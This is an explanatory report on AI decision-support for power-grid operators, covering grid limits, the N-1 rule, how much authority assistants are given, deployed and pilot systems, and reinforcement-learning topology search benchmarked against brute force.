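# AI assistants for power-grid operators: designing, checking and overseeing machine advice in the control room

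## What grid operators do and why they might want an assistant

A transmission grid is the network of high-voltage lines, transformers and substations that carries electricity from power stations, wind farms and solar parks to the regions that use it. The organisation that runs it is called a transmission system operator. In its control room, a small team of operators on shift watches the network around the clock and keeps every line and voltage within limits. An AI assistant for these operators is software that uses machine learning to inform or advise them. It might pick out the alarm that matters, propose a switching action or find the procedure that applies, but the operator decides whether to act.

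Feedback controls adjust generators to keep supply and demand in balance, but people in the control room take most other control actions, talking to field crews and other control centres as they go. *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (Anderson, Kincic and colleagues, 2024), written for Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, describes this practice and reports that American operators mostly come from line and substation crews or from running reactors and power plants aboard navy vessels. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) describes the operators at RTE, the French transmission system operator, as highly trained engineers. In both countries, operators choose actions largely from experience and use simulation to check them.

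### How power divides, and the limits it runs into

Nobody can send power down a chosen line. It divides over all the available paths, and the share on each path depends on reactance, the path's opposition to alternating current. A common approximation, the DC power flow, puts the flow on a line at

P = (θ₁ − θ₂) / x

where x is the line's reactance and θ₁ and θ₂ are the phase angles at its two ends, meaning how far the alternating voltage at each place runs ahead of a common reference. Suppose 900 megawatts (MW) must travel from a group of power stations to a city over two lines, and line B has twice the reactance of line A. Both lines join the same two points, so the angle difference is the same for both, and A carries 600 MW while B carries 300 MW. If A is over its limit and B has room to spare, the operator has no valve to turn. The only options are to change where power enters and leaves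 the network, or to change the network itself.

The DC approximation is fast but does not calculate voltage. The AC power flow calculation takes longer because it solves the full nonlinear equations for the voltage at every substation and the flow on every line.

Thermal limits exist because current heats equipment. A hot line sags towards the trees below it, and the insulation in a transformer degrades faster as its windings warm up. Equipment owners therefore supply several ratings for each item. PJM, which runs the grid across much of the eastern United States, teaches its operators that the normal rating is a load that equipment can carry indefinitely. Emergency ratings are higher, and the highest is the "load dump" rating, at which a line should last 15 minutes without disconnecting. The ratings change with the weather. In one training example, a rise in air temperature from 86 to 95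 degrees Fahrenheit lowers the normal limit by almost 3 percent.

Operators keep voltage within limits by managing reactive power, the part of the flow that sustains the electric and magnetic fields in lines and motors and does no net work. Reactive power travels poorly over long distances, so it has to be supplied near where it is needed. Lines absorb it when heavily loaded, which lowers voltage, and produce it when lightly loaded, which raises voltage. Operators correct this with capacitors, which supply reactive power, with reactors, which absorb it, and with the voltage settings of generators. Engineers express voltage "per unit", as a fraction of the nominal value. Above 1.10 per unit, insulation in transformers and motors degrades quickly. Low voltage does less visible harm, since most customers notice little more than dimmer bulbs, but it can be an early sign of voltage collapse. As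 voltage falls, lines draw more current to deliver the same power and so absorb more reactive power, which lowers the voltage further. Capacitors also supply less reactive power as voltage falls.

Stability limits protect the grid as a whole. All the conventional generators on an interconnected grid turn in step, and if the angles between distant regions grow too large, the generators can fall out of step and the grid can split. Transmission system operators usually express these limits as a cap on the megawatts that may cross a given group of lines. Operators also use rules of thumb for long lines. Anderson and colleagues list one for voltage collapse, which is to be wary when a 500-kilovolt line carries 500 MW over 500 miles, or a 345-kilovolt line carries 300 MW over 300 miles.

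### The N-1 rule and the cascade it guards against

Under the N-1 rule, the grid must stay within its limits both now and after the sudden loss of any single element, such as a line, a transformer or a generator. Engineers call such a loss a contingency. PJM's transmission operations manual (2026) requires that every flow stay within its normal rating, and that every remaining flow would stay within its emergency rating immediately after any single failure. After an actual failure, operators have 30 minutes to bring the grid back to a state that could survive the next one.

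The N-1 rule can greatly reduce how much power lines may deliver. If line A in the example above has a limit of 700 MW and line B has a limit of 400 MW, the pair can deliver 1,050 MW with both in service before A reaches its limit. Under the N-1 rule they may deliver only 400 MW, because B would have to carry everything if A failed. The reduction is usually smaller on real grids, which have more paths and emergency ratings that allow some extra flow for a while. Still, a large part of an operator's work is preventing overloads that would occur only if equipment failed.

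Operators accept that cost to prevent cascades. When a line carries far more than its rating, protective relays disconnect it, or it sags into a tree and short-circuits. Its flow moves at once to the neighbouring lines, which may then exceed their own ratings and disconnect too, as happened in the North American blackout of August 2003. Anderson and colleagues give an example on a synthetic grid. Of three lines between Seattle and Renton, one is out of service and the other two each carry about 70 percent of their limit. An experienced operator adds 70 and 70 and sees that losing either line would put the other at 140 percent, an overload of 40 percent. The computer calculated an overload of 34.8 percent, presumably because some of the power would flow by other routes.

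### From measurement to action

A small or medium-sized control room receives thousands of measurements from the field every few seconds: flows, voltages, and the open or closed position of switches. Some are missing, some are wrong, and they rarely agree exactly. State estimation turns them into one consistent picture. In its standard form it searches for the set of voltages and angles, x, that minimises

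Σ wᵢ (zᵢ − hᵢ(x))²

Here zᵢ is a meter reading, hᵢ(x) is what that meter would show if the grid were in state x, and wᵢ is the weight engineers give to the meter. Surplus readings let engineers detect a faulty one. PJM therefore generally wants redundant metering around a line, such as readings at both ends plus some on neighbouring equipment, before it will adjust generation to relieve that line.

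Contingency analysis starts from this picture. The software removes one element, computes the new flows and voltages, lists every limit they would break, then restores the element and moves to the next. For the western North American grid, this can mean more than 9,000 cases per run, including some credible double losses, such as two lines on the same tower. North American standards require an assessment at least every 30 minutes, and Anderson and colleagues report that most utilities run one every 5 minutes, which leaves time to repair the model if a run fails. When a single case has no solution, the operator has to treat it as a possible voltage collapse and usually phones an engineer to find out whether the grid or the model is at fault.

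Contingency analysis can report no problems even when the loss of a piece of equipment would endanger the grid. It calculates the state the grid would settle into after the loss and assumes that the grid gets there safely, but losing a big generator can set off oscillations that disconnect other plants before the grid settles. It also generally does not model which equipment would disconnect next, so it can miss a cascade. Separate stability programs can catch some of these problems, but they need detailed models and a lot of computing power, and fewer control rooms run the most demanding ones.

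If the list shows a broken limit, the operator looks for a remedial action. Gary Klein's model of recognition-primed decision-making, first developed from the work of firefighters, describes how experts usually choose an action under time pressure. They recognise the situation as similar to an earlier one and imagine the result of the first plausible action that comes to mind. They consider another only if they expect the first to fail, rather than comparing many options from the start. Grid operators also test the action in a simulator's study mode, where they load a snapshot of the current grid, apply the action, and rerun the contingency analysis to see whether it causes another problem.

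In North America, the operator then submits the plan to a reliability coordinator, which oversees a whole region. After approval, the operator gives instructions by voice and the recipient repeats them back. Some of the switching is done by remote control. For the rest, a crew drives to the substation and turns a crank.

### Remedial actions, by cost and speed

Operators sort remedial actions by cost. In American control rooms, the categories are non-cost actions, off-cost actions (which move generation away from its cheapest pattern) and emergency actions, and operators try them in that order.

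| Remedial action | Who bears the cost | How fast it works |
|---|---|---|
| Topology change: switching a line, or regrouping connections in a substation. Switching capacitors and reactors belongs to the same cost class | Nobody directly | Quick by remote control, slower if a crew must travel |
| Redispatch: raising some generators and lowering others, starting a plant, curtailing wind or solar | The transmission system operator, and in the end its customers | Minutes for a plant already running, sometimes hours for one that must start |
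| Load shedding: disconnecting customers | The people who lose supply | Fast: at PJM, the local grid owner must begin within 5 minutes of the order |

A topology change alters the paths that power can take. Opening one line can shift power from an overloaded neighbouring line to a route with spare capacity. This uses no fuel, but it can leave the grid with fewer paths, so the operator has to check the change against the whole list of contingencies.

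Timing is difficult because the most drastic action is also one of the fastest, while redispatch, which almost everyone would prefer, may need hours of notice. An operator who waits to see whether a problem will go away can lose the chance to redispatch and be left with the drastic option. Marot and colleagues note that operators sometimes have to decide on using batteries and redispatch before a problem occurs.

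### One decision without AI: the Logan–Sprigg line

*A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) traces one such decision in detail, as background to an experiment with a machine-learning assistant. The grid is a standard test network with 118 substations. All lines in the area are carrying power normally, but contingency analysis shows that losing the line between Logan and Sprigg would drop the voltage at one location to 0.80 per unit, which would be about 110 kilovolts at a 138-kilovolt substation.

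The operator first looks up how serious this is. The table below gives the limits from the manual used in the experiment. They apply to simulated voltages, meaning those that would follow a contingency. The last column gives the deadlines from PJM's manual of May 2026.

| Limit | Per unit | Actions in the experiment's manual | Deadline there | Deadline at PJM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency high | 1.10 | Non-cost actions | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
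| Normal high | 1.05 | Non-cost actions | None | Not listed |
| Normal low | 0.95 | Non-cost actions | None | None |
| Emergency low | 0.92 | Non-cost actions, no load shedding | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Load dump low | 0.90 | Load shedding too, if voltage collapse is possible | 15 minutes | 5 minutes |

At 0.80, the simulated voltage is far below the load-dump limit, the lowest of the limits. The operator has 15 minutes to act and may go as far as disconnecting customers. PJM's current manual gives 5 minutes for the same limit, though a note below its table gives 30 minutes for load shedding. If the actual voltage, rather than the simulated one, had fallen below this limit, PJM's deadline would be "immediate".

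Next the operator traces the cause to a large load at a substation called Holsto, which has nothing nearby to support its voltage. The operator then works through a series of yes-or-no questions. The voltage is below 0.92, and there are no capacitors or reactors nearby to switch. The closest generator, at Glen L, is not running but is available, so the operator requests a start. The voltage is still below 0.92 and there is no other generator nearby, so load shedding is required, and the operator plans an emergency disconnection of load at Holsto. The operator does all this in the simulator first, and begins to coordinate and carry out the plan only after checking that it creates no new violations.

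The written procedure leaves a good deal to judgement. It permits load shedding only if voltage collapse is possible, but the chain does not include that question, so someone still has to answer it. The experiment's table also lists only "non-cost" actions, although starting the Glen L generator costs money. PJM's wording for the corresponding limits includes off-cost actions. A plant that needs an hour to start cannot help meet a 15-minute deadline, however sensible the request looks in a simulator. The operator ends up cutting off customers because of a line that has not failed and probably will not fail that day. Real operators faced this choice after a violent storm in Ohio in June 2022, when they called for 500 MW of load shedding in advance to prevent a cascade.

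### Why the work is getting harder

Experience and a simulator serve operators well when the grid and the problem are familiar, but several changes are making both less familiar. Renewable sources now generate half of the European Union's electricity, according to *Key developments in EU electricity and gas markets* (2026) from ACER, the EU's agency for energy regulators. Daily price swings were about five times as large in 2025 as in 2020. Wind and solar output depends on the weather, so the pattern of flows can shift within hours, and an action that worked last spring may not work in the new pattern. Marot and colleagues add that an operator can need months of training to learn an unfamiliar part of the grid.

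Renewable plants also change how voltage behaves. They connect through power electronics, which typically offer a narrower range of reactive power than the conventional generators the plants displace. Anderson and colleagues warn that low-voltage violations can therefore appear under conditions that did not previously cause them. Rooftop solar can also send power from local networks back into the transmission grid, reversing the usual flow. One transmission system operator told the researchers that this had recently forced it to plan for more expensive generation.

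Margins are shrinking as well. Equipment is ageing and public opposition slows the building of lines, so existing lines run closer to their limits. The cost of managing congestion is a rough measure of this strain. In the EU it came to 4.3 billion euros in 2024 and involved 60 terawatt-hours, about as much electricity as Austria uses, according to ACER's *Transmission capacities for cross-zonal electricity trade and grid congestion management* (2025). *ACER*, in the Greek trade publication iEnergeia.gr, reports that the agency's figure for 2025 was 5.4 billion euros, with a growing share going to voltage control after the blackout in Spain and Portugal. Ta Nea's *Η ΕΕ επιστρατεύει τα έσοδα από την ηλεκτρική συμφόρηση για νέες διασυνδέσεις* (2026) reports a European Commission estimate that congestion cost 5.2 billion euros in 2022 and could cost 26 billion in 2030. The figures for 2022 to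 2025 do not yet show such a steep rise, and ACER and the Commission may count costs differently. These costs do not measure workload directly, but much of the money pays for remedial actions that someone had to choose.

Evidence about the load on operators is thinner. Kroposki's *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, a slide presentation from the US National Laboratory of the Rockies, describes alarm floods of 1,000 an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds, and outage studies with 1,000 scenarios to run in half an hour. The slides give no source for either number. Marot and colleagues describe operators watching dozens of screens that show a great deal of information but almost no recommendations, and they expect the volume of data to grow a hundredfold to a thousandfold. They also point out that current tools assess one snapshot at a time, so operators have to work out for themselves how a decision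 made now will limit their choices in three hours. These descriptions are more testimony than measurement, and they come from people who are designing assistants. The same is true of the RTE group's hope that assistance could hold the rise in operating costs to a few percent instead of a doubling.

Existing rule-based tools apply instructions that experts wrote in advance, and simulators calculate the result of an action that somebody has already thought of. Machine learning can learn from many past or simulated grid states which problems and actions deserve attention, and can quickly suggest candidates for the simulator and the operator to examine. Researchers have proposed artificial intelligence for contingency analysis since the 1970s, but Anderson and colleagues found in 2024 that few if any of the machine-learning tools had reached utility control rooms. They blame the grid's constantly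 changing connections, which make it hard to assemble valid training data.

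## Deciding what the assistant may do

"AI in the control room" can mean software that sorts alarms or software that could open circuit breakers. Whoever builds or buys an assistant has to decide early how much it may do within that range, because the choice determines what an error can do and who has a chance to stop it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into acquiring information, integrating it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. The ladder below splits those stages more finely. Its examples come from the Logan–Sprigg case, in which losing one line would cause dangerously low voltage and the operator has 15 minutes to act.

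| What the assistant does | What an error could cause | Who can still catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Sorts alarms | The low-voltage warning sits far down the list while the 15 minutes run out | An operator who reads the full contingency list, or the reliability coordinator |
| Retrieves procedures | The operator works from an outdated table of limits | The operator, if the answer links to the original page |
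| Predicts problems | Nobody starts a slow power plant in time | The next contingency analysis, perhaps too late for the plant to help |
| Lists options | The list omits the Glen L generator, so load shedding looks like the only choice | An operator who knows the area |
| Recommends one action | The operator plans to disconnect more customers than necessary | The operator in study mode, then the reliability coordinator |
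| Prepares the action for approval | The plan is right, but the instructions name the wrong breaker | The operator, the coordinator, or the person who repeats the instruction back |
| Executes the action | Customers lose supply for no reason | Nobody beforehand, unless a separate check blocks the command |

Each rung gives the assistant more authority, but errors on a lower rung can be harder to catch than errors on a higher one. An operator can see a bad recommendation on the screen and test it in study mode, but may not notice an important alarm that a sorter has put at the bottom of a long list. An alarm sorter therefore needs its own safeguards, such as keeping the unsorted list within easy reach and never hiding a broken limit that the contingency analysis has found.

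An operator can accept or reject a single recommendation, but has to compare the options when the assistant lists several with their strengths and weaknesses. Leyli-abadi and colleagues expect such lists to reduce both excessive and insufficient reliance on the assistant, but they base this on design theory and do not measure it.

Operators may also have reasons for refusing an option that are missing from the software, and they can't raise them beforehand if the software executes its first choice without asking. In *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026) showed operators proposed topology changes, asked "would you switch this topology, and if not why?", and turned the answers into constraints for future software. The constraints include voltage limits, whether the switching is feasible, and coordination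 with neighbouring grids, according to *Special Report for SC C2 Power System Operation and Control*, a 2026 review by De Oliveira, Jacobs and colleagues for the international grid engineers' association CIGRE.

### RTE's design for an assistant

Researchers at RTE in France want to replace the control room's dozens of screens with a single interface organised by task. Marot and colleagues call this "hypervision". Background software would turn alarms, forecasts and simulation results into tasks, such as dealing with an overload expected at 9:00. Each task would show the problem, its priority, the time left, related events, the people involved, and the available actions with their expected effects. It would also record the operator's decision. Operators could add tasks, change their order or share them with a colleague.

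Either the operator or the assistant could start an exchange. If the afternoon's wind forecast were very uncertain, the operator could ask to follow the regional total for now, and the assistant would switch to more detailed forecasts as the afternoon approached. If a request were ambiguous, the assistant would ask for clarification. It would also store corrections, such as that a line is under maintenance until a certain date. The researchers want it to interrupt less often and more briefly when the grid is under stress. After each action, it would report how the grid's condition changed, which operators often do not learn today.

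The operator would remain responsible for the grid. Marot and colleagues compare a trained model to human intuition, which recognises familiar patterns quickly, and leave slow, deliberate reasoning to the operator. They also want the assistant to strengthen operators' skills. Operators who depend on persuasive recommendations could lose the detailed knowledge of their area that they would need if the software failed.

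Marot and colleagues write that neither the operator nor the software should control the whole exchange, yet the operator answers for the result. The software would usually propose the order of tasks, which largely determines what gets attention. An operator can rearrange the tasks on the screen, but may not know about a problem if the software never created a task for it. The operator therefore needs access to the underlying alarms and contingency results, even if the single interface is meant to make looking at them unnecessary.

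Marot and colleagues present a design and guidelines, but no trial with operators. They recommend starting with routine, time-consuming, low-value tasks and gradually adding more interaction. By contrast, power-system research usually concentrates on the most critical situations.

### Scales from railways and aviation

Railways use five grades of automation. At GoA0, a driver runs the train without automatic protection. GoA1 adds that protection, GoA2 is semi-automatic, GoA3 is driverless and GoA4 is unattended. A conventional control room already resembles GoA1, because protective relays disconnect equipment without the operator's approval. Marot and colleagues consider their assistant closest to GoA2, but they find the scale a poor fit because its upper grades are meant to remove the driver, and it barely covers how a person and a machine exchange information or how several people in a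 control room coordinate.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency separates assistance from human–AI teaming, and Leyli-abadi and colleagues make a similar distinction for power grids, railways and air traffic. They describe three modes:

- **AI-assisted full human control:** software gathers and combines information and may suggest decisions, but a person carries out every action.
- **Joint human–AI decision-making:** both can observe, decide and act, so each needs to know what the other is doing.
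- **Full AI-based control:** a person directs self-contained automatic functions and takes over in finer detail if one of them fails.

The railway grades mostly describe how much of the driver's work a machine has taken over. The modes also describe how the work is shared, which matters more in a control room, where an operator might accept automatic voltage adjustment but insist on choosing every topology change. Leyli-abadi and colleagues therefore reject a single division of tasks for all situations. They place GridOptions, the Dutch tool described below, in the full human control mode and want evidence that it is reliable, robust and explainable before anyone tries a more advanced mode.

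The comparison with trains is also limited because a train can usually brake to a halt if its automation fails, whereas a transmission grid has to keep supplying customers while people work out what went wrong. Taking over manually is therefore much harder for a grid operator, who may have to do it during the event that the software could not handle.

### How much time there is to check

The same advice carries a different risk when operators are planning for the next day than during an emergency. GridOptions, a tool from the Dutch transmission system operator TenneT, suggests ways to regroup connections in substations to relieve overloaded lines. TenneT assesses the next day's grid security in the evening, so Viebahn, Kop and colleagues could give the tool about an hour to compute (*GridOptions Tool*). It covers nine substations in part of the 110-kilovolt grid. It narrows a very large number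 of possible plans to about 20 or 30, checks them with an AC power flow calculation in the simulator that operators already use, and displays the results.

The operator sees the highest loading at each point in the day, with and without a contingency, and how many substations each plan would change. The interface also marks equipment that nobody can switch remotely. The operator can inspect the plans and choose one, perhaps using information that was unavailable when the calculation started. A bad plan could do damage only if it passed both this review and the next day's contingency analyses.

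An hour of computing would be useless when the operator has 15 minutes to act. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) describes a laboratory assistant that ranks topology changes on a test grid in less than a second and lets the operator test each one in a power flow simulation. At that speed, the main limit is the time the operator needs to understand the suggestion, check it, coordinate with others and give the instructions. For real networks, NESO, which operates Britain's transmission system, found that the DC approximation was fast enough for optimising topology against thermal overloads, but that existing methods, particularly those using AC power flow, were still too slow for decisions within a day or from one day to the next.

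Advice prepared further ahead leaves more time for checking but is more uncertain, because day-ahead advice depends on forecasts of weather and demand, while real-time advice can use current measurements. Marot and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with an operator who starts work at 7:00 and sees two forecast problems. One area may have an overload around 9:00, for which three corrective actions are available. Another may have a problem around 8:30, for which there is only one preventive action, and it takes so long to work that the operator has a couple of minutes to decide.

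Waiting is better for the 9:00 problem, because a new simulation at 8:00 shows that it has disappeared, but waiting would rule out the only remedy for the 8:30 problem. Ranking the two problems only by severity would miss this difference. The assistant also needs to show the latest time at which each action would still work, how uncertain the forecast is, and whether an action in one area would make another less secure.

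Errors can still cause harm when the work is done even further ahead. The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) reviews requests to take equipment out of service, and planning can begin 90 to 120 days in advance. Reviewers have several chances to correct a mistake, but Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan warn in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* that inaccurate or incomplete requests can cause problems in real-time operation. An undetected error could lead operators to rely on a line that will be out of service.

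### When people are too slow

Marot and colleagues argue that running a grid requires coordination, responsibility, accountability and explanation, which for now only people can reasonably provide. An operator can call a neighbouring control room, learn that a crew cannot reach a substation, and reject a plan that looked fine in the simulator. Operators who make decisions regularly also keep the skills they will need when the software fails.

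Coordination is a problem even if each assistant works well by itself. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes simulations in which overall grid performance began to slip as more grid operators gained AI capabilities. Operators with AI chose from a much wider range of actions, and the others struggled to understand and respond to their unexpected moves. Although this result comes from a model rather than a working grid, it suggests that testing one control room in isolation could miss an important risk.

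None of these arguments helps if harm arrives before a person can respond. Human approval is useful only when

t(notice) + t(understand) + t(check) + t(act) < t(harm)

where each t is the time needed for that step and t(harm) is the time before serious damage or a cascade. An operator can often meet this condition when a line has a 15-minute emergency rating. Nobody can meet it for a short circuit that a relay must clear in a fraction of a second.

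Grids therefore already rely on automatic action. De Oliveira and colleagues describe a scheme for Mumbai that opens predetermined breakers to separate the city's network from the surrounding grid, then uses live measurements to balance supply and demand inside it. Engineers can decide in advance when such a scheme should act and test it under those conditions. The need for speed supports automation, but not necessarily machine learning. A trained model might handle a wider range of events than a fixed rule, but rare and extreme events are the least likely to appear in its training data.

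Automatic control with machine learning is easier to defend when each action is small, reversible and subject to separate limits. Voltage control is a plausible example. De Oliveira and colleagues report operational results from Japan's Nagano region, where neural networks and random forests, trained in advance, recommend control settings during operation. Adjusting generator voltages flexibly significantly reduced the switching of capacitors and reactors while keeping voltage within its target range. They call the system a controller but also say that it recommends settings, so it is unclear from their review whether a person approves each change.

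### Which systems are in use

TenneT's GridOptions has one of the clearest claims to operational use. Leyli-abadi and colleagues say it supports decisions in the control room. Jan Viebahn of TenneT co-wrote both their paper and the one on the tool, so the transmission system operator has confirmed the claim, but an independent evaluator has not. The first version was a standalone tool with a simple interface. It searched for plans using conventional calculation and optimisation, without a trained model, so it counts as AI only in a broad sense.

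California's Genie is harder to classify. CAISO and the software company Open Access Technology International (OATI) developed it to check requests to take equipment out of service, find similar past cases and retrieve procedures. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* reports that staff were testing four software agents individually in July 2025. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, writing for CAISO, say that Genie's suggestions will remain advisory and that operators will retain final authority. At the end of the year, CAISO's chief executive still called it a pilot (Mainzer, 2025, *California ISO 2025 year in review*).

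In *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, OATI's account of a 2026 conference panel, Khuhro makes the stronger claim that Genie is "live in a production environment". A CAISO adviser spoke on the panel, but the wording comes from OATI, the vendor, so it does not amount to confirmation from CAISO. Khuhro also mentions "autonomous" agents that can start an analysis or issue an alert without a request, though reviewers still make the final decision.

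The reported performance figures don't show whether Genie saves analysts time. Khuhro reports that Genie analyses more than 500 requests for the next day in under eight minutes each night, before staff begin their reviews. Those reviews take around 40 hours of analyst time for each day of outages. CAISO's first measure of success was whether total review time would fall, but Khuhro gives no figure for that. Genie's analysis could save many hours of work, or it could add another report for staff to check.

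The German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB-AST offers GridCompanion, a language-model assistant for analysing faults and grid data. According to VDE dialog's *Grid operations* (2026), it runs on local computers, can read from existing applications but not control them, and leaves all decisions to people. The article says that tests in operational grid environments have begun, but does not name a grid operator that could confirm this.

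Other projects are further from routine use. *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), from the US National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR), presents eGridGPT, which combines language models, grid simulations and visual displays. In *Control Room of the Future*, Choi (2026) shows an alarm dashboard from the project and lists obstacles to adoption, including confidential training data and security rules that prevent utilities from using the cloud. GridMind, a research prototype from Argonne National Laboratory, uses language models to run grid calculations.

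In France, RTE contributed to InteractiveAI, an open-source platform that IRT SystemX's *Revolutionizing the supervision and control of critical systems* (2025) describes as an interactive assistant for several industries. RTE's *Stage*, an internship advertisement for March 2026, still places the company's assistant work in the research and development department. In Britain, NESO's *AI First design discovery and prototyping* describes the control-room support in its Volta programme as something to prototype. *UK's NESO partners with Alphabet's Tapestry on Grand Optimiser project* (Latief, 2025) reports a separate Volta project to improve dispatch, the choice of which plants run and at what output.

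De Oliveira and colleagues also include 2026 papers from Switzerland and India. Swissgrid's method estimates the risk of contingencies and cascades from planning through to real-time operation. An Indian monitoring suite warns control centres about possible generation shortages. The descriptions of these two tools do not mention machine learning, so neither is clearly an AI assistant. For China, Leyli-abadi and colleagues cite a proposal by Fan and colleagues to reassign tasks between operators and software as conditions change, but this does not show that such a system has been deployed.

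| System | Owner or developer | Function | Authority | Status and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GridOptions | TenneT, Netherlands | Finds topology changes for the next day | Lists options | Limited operational use, 2025 |
| Nagano voltage control | Grid in the Nagano region, Japan | Sets voltage and reactive power controls | Recommends settings; human approval unclear | Operational results reported, 2026 |
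| Genie | CAISO and OATI, United States | Checks outage requests and retrieves procedures | Advises reviewers | Pilot according to CAISO, 2025; in production according to OATI, 2026 |
| GridCompanion | Fraunhofer IOSB-AST, Germany | Analyses faults and grid data | Read-only | Tests at unnamed sites, 2026 |
| Volta | NESO, Britain | Supports control-room decisions and dispatch | Decision support | Prototypes and innovation projects, 2025 |
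| InteractiveAI | IRT SystemX with RTE and others, France | Provides a shared assistant interface | Advises operators | Research platform, 2025; related RTE work still in research, 2026 |
| eGridGPT | National Laboratory of the Rockies, United States | Interprets alarms, data and simulations | Advises operators | Laboratory work, 2026 |
| GridMind | Argonne National Laboratory, United States | Runs grid calculations through language models | Supports analysis | Research prototype, 2025 |

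## Producing advice with trained agents and search

Topology changes cost almost nothing to make, but good ones are hard to find. An operator who knows an area will remember a few that have worked before. Software can try far more, either by searching systematically or by training a model to predict which ones are worth examining further. Several of the systems below do both.

### Counting the options

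In a substation, lines, generators and loads connect to busbars, which are thick metal conductors. Many substations have two busbars, joined by a switch called a coupler. While the coupler is closed, the two busbars act as one electrical point. Opening it splits the substation into two points, and power can then pass directly only between elements on the same busbar. Operators can therefore reroute power by choosing which elements share a busbar.

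If ten elements connect to a substation, each can go on either busbar, which gives 2^10 = 1,024 arrangements. Swapping the two busbars makes no electrical difference, so only half of these, 2^9 = 512, are distinct. Software then removes the invalid ones, such as those that leave a generator alone on a busbar. Choices at several substations multiply, so two such substations have 262,144 combinations and three have more than 134 million.

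Software also cannot find the best combination by adding up the best single changes, because each change redistributes power across the whole network. NESO's *Network Topology Optimisation*, a review of tools and research, warns that the benefit of an optimal set of changes does not indicate what happens if operators make only some of them. Each combination also has to work under the listed contingencies, and a plan for tomorrow has to work at every hour of the day.

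Researchers therefore shorten the list of possible actions before training. A standard test grid with 14 substations has 405 single actions, or 203 without duplicates. A larger one with 118 substations, used in a 2022 competition, has 72,958. The Viennese company enliteAI, whose agent won that competition, ran a brute-force search and kept only the 2,000 actions that the search selected most often. This made training feasible, but the agent cannot recommend any of the other 70,958 actions, even if one of them is the only one that would fix the problem.

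### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by letting it act in a simulator and scoring the results. Most researchers working on topology use Grid2Op, a simulator from RTE that replays days or weeks of generation and demand in five-minute steps. At each step the agent receives an observation, which can include each line's loading as a fraction of its limit, generator output, demand, the current connections and a forecast. It then chooses an action, such as regrouping the connections at one substation or switching one line. Some versions also let the agent redispatch generators, limit wind and solar output, and use batteries.

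The simulator calculates the new flows and returns a reward. enliteAI's reward penalises the total overload across all lines. A line that stays above its limit for a few steps disconnects, and one above 200 percent of its limit disconnects at once. The run ends if the grid can no longer supply its customers.

The agent's policy, usually a neural network, turns each observation into a probability for every available action. Its choices are more or less random at first, but over many runs the training program adjusts the network so that actions followed by higher rewards become more likely. An agent can learn this way from thousands of blackouts, which would be unacceptable on a real grid, but it learns only about the simulated grid.

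### From an overload to a ranked list

Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control*, turned enliteAI's competition agent into a demonstration assistant. It works in five steps:

1. A monitoring program watches for a line that will exceed its limit, or for an unexpected event such as an outage. While the grid is safe, the agent stays idle.
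2. When a problem appears, the policy network proposes promising actions and a tree search explores them, including sequences of several actions.
3. A simulator calculates the effect of each candidate. It can also run a contingency analysis on the resulting grid.
4. The assistant ranks the best candidates.
5. The operator sees the list, tries candidates in a power flow simulation and confirms one. The monitoring program then starts again from the new state of the grid.

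The assistant produced its recommendations in under three seconds, but the "live" grid in the demonstration was a Grid2Op simulation, and the researchers report no trial with operators.

### What tree search adds

The simplest way to use a simulator is to try every action once and take the one that leaves the lowest loading. This "greedy" method can clear an overload at 9:00 with a change that leaves no good options at 9:30. Tree search looks further ahead by simulating an action, then further actions from the resulting state, building a tree of possible futures.

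Following every branch would take far too long. AlphaZero, which DeepMind developed for chess, shogi and Go, decides which branch to extend next by choosing the action a in state s with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

Q(s,a) is the average value the search has found so far after that action, and P(s,a) is the probability the policy network gives it. N(s) counts the visits to the state, N(s,a) counts how often the search has tried the action in that state, and c sets the weight of the second term. The first term favours actions that have turned out well, and the second favours actions to which the network gives a high probability but which the search has rarely tried. After each search, the training program adjusts the network to better match what the search found, and the improved network makes the next search shorter.

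enliteAI changed three parts of this for the grid. AlphaZero normally trains a second estimate of how good each position is, but enliteAI simply assumed that the present reward would stay about the same for a while, which worked better on its small computing budget. It also ended each search once enough safe outcomes had turned up, and then picked the action that kept the simulated grid running longest. With these changes, 64 processor cores and one graphics processor were enough for training. The original AlphaZero used 5,000 specialised chips just to generate games.

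*Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* reports results from 520 simulated weeks on the 118-substation grid, with lines disconnecting at random.

| Method | Time steps survived | Computing time per step | Average redispatch and curtailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 19.2% | 9 ms | None |
| Redispatch and curtailment only | 74.5% | 31 ms | 989 MW |
| Brute force: simulate all 2,000 actions, take the best | 61.1% | 153 ms | None |
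| Policy network's first choice, without simulation | 50.4% | 13 ms | None |
| Best of the network's top 25 after simulation | 65.3% | 34 ms | None |
| Tree search that can see the actual future | 76.9% | 1,714 ms | None |
| Network's top 5, combined with redispatch | 82.1% | 53 ms | 396 MW |

The network alone did worse than brute force, but when a simulator tested its top 25 suggestions, it did better than brute force and took less than a quarter as long. The tree-search figure is an upper bound, because a real control room has only forecasts of the hours ahead. The combined method in the last row cut redispatch and curtailment by 60 percent. The network's first choice was the best one to combine with redispatch in only 65 percent of cases, so a tool that passed on just that choice would have missed a better option in the rest.

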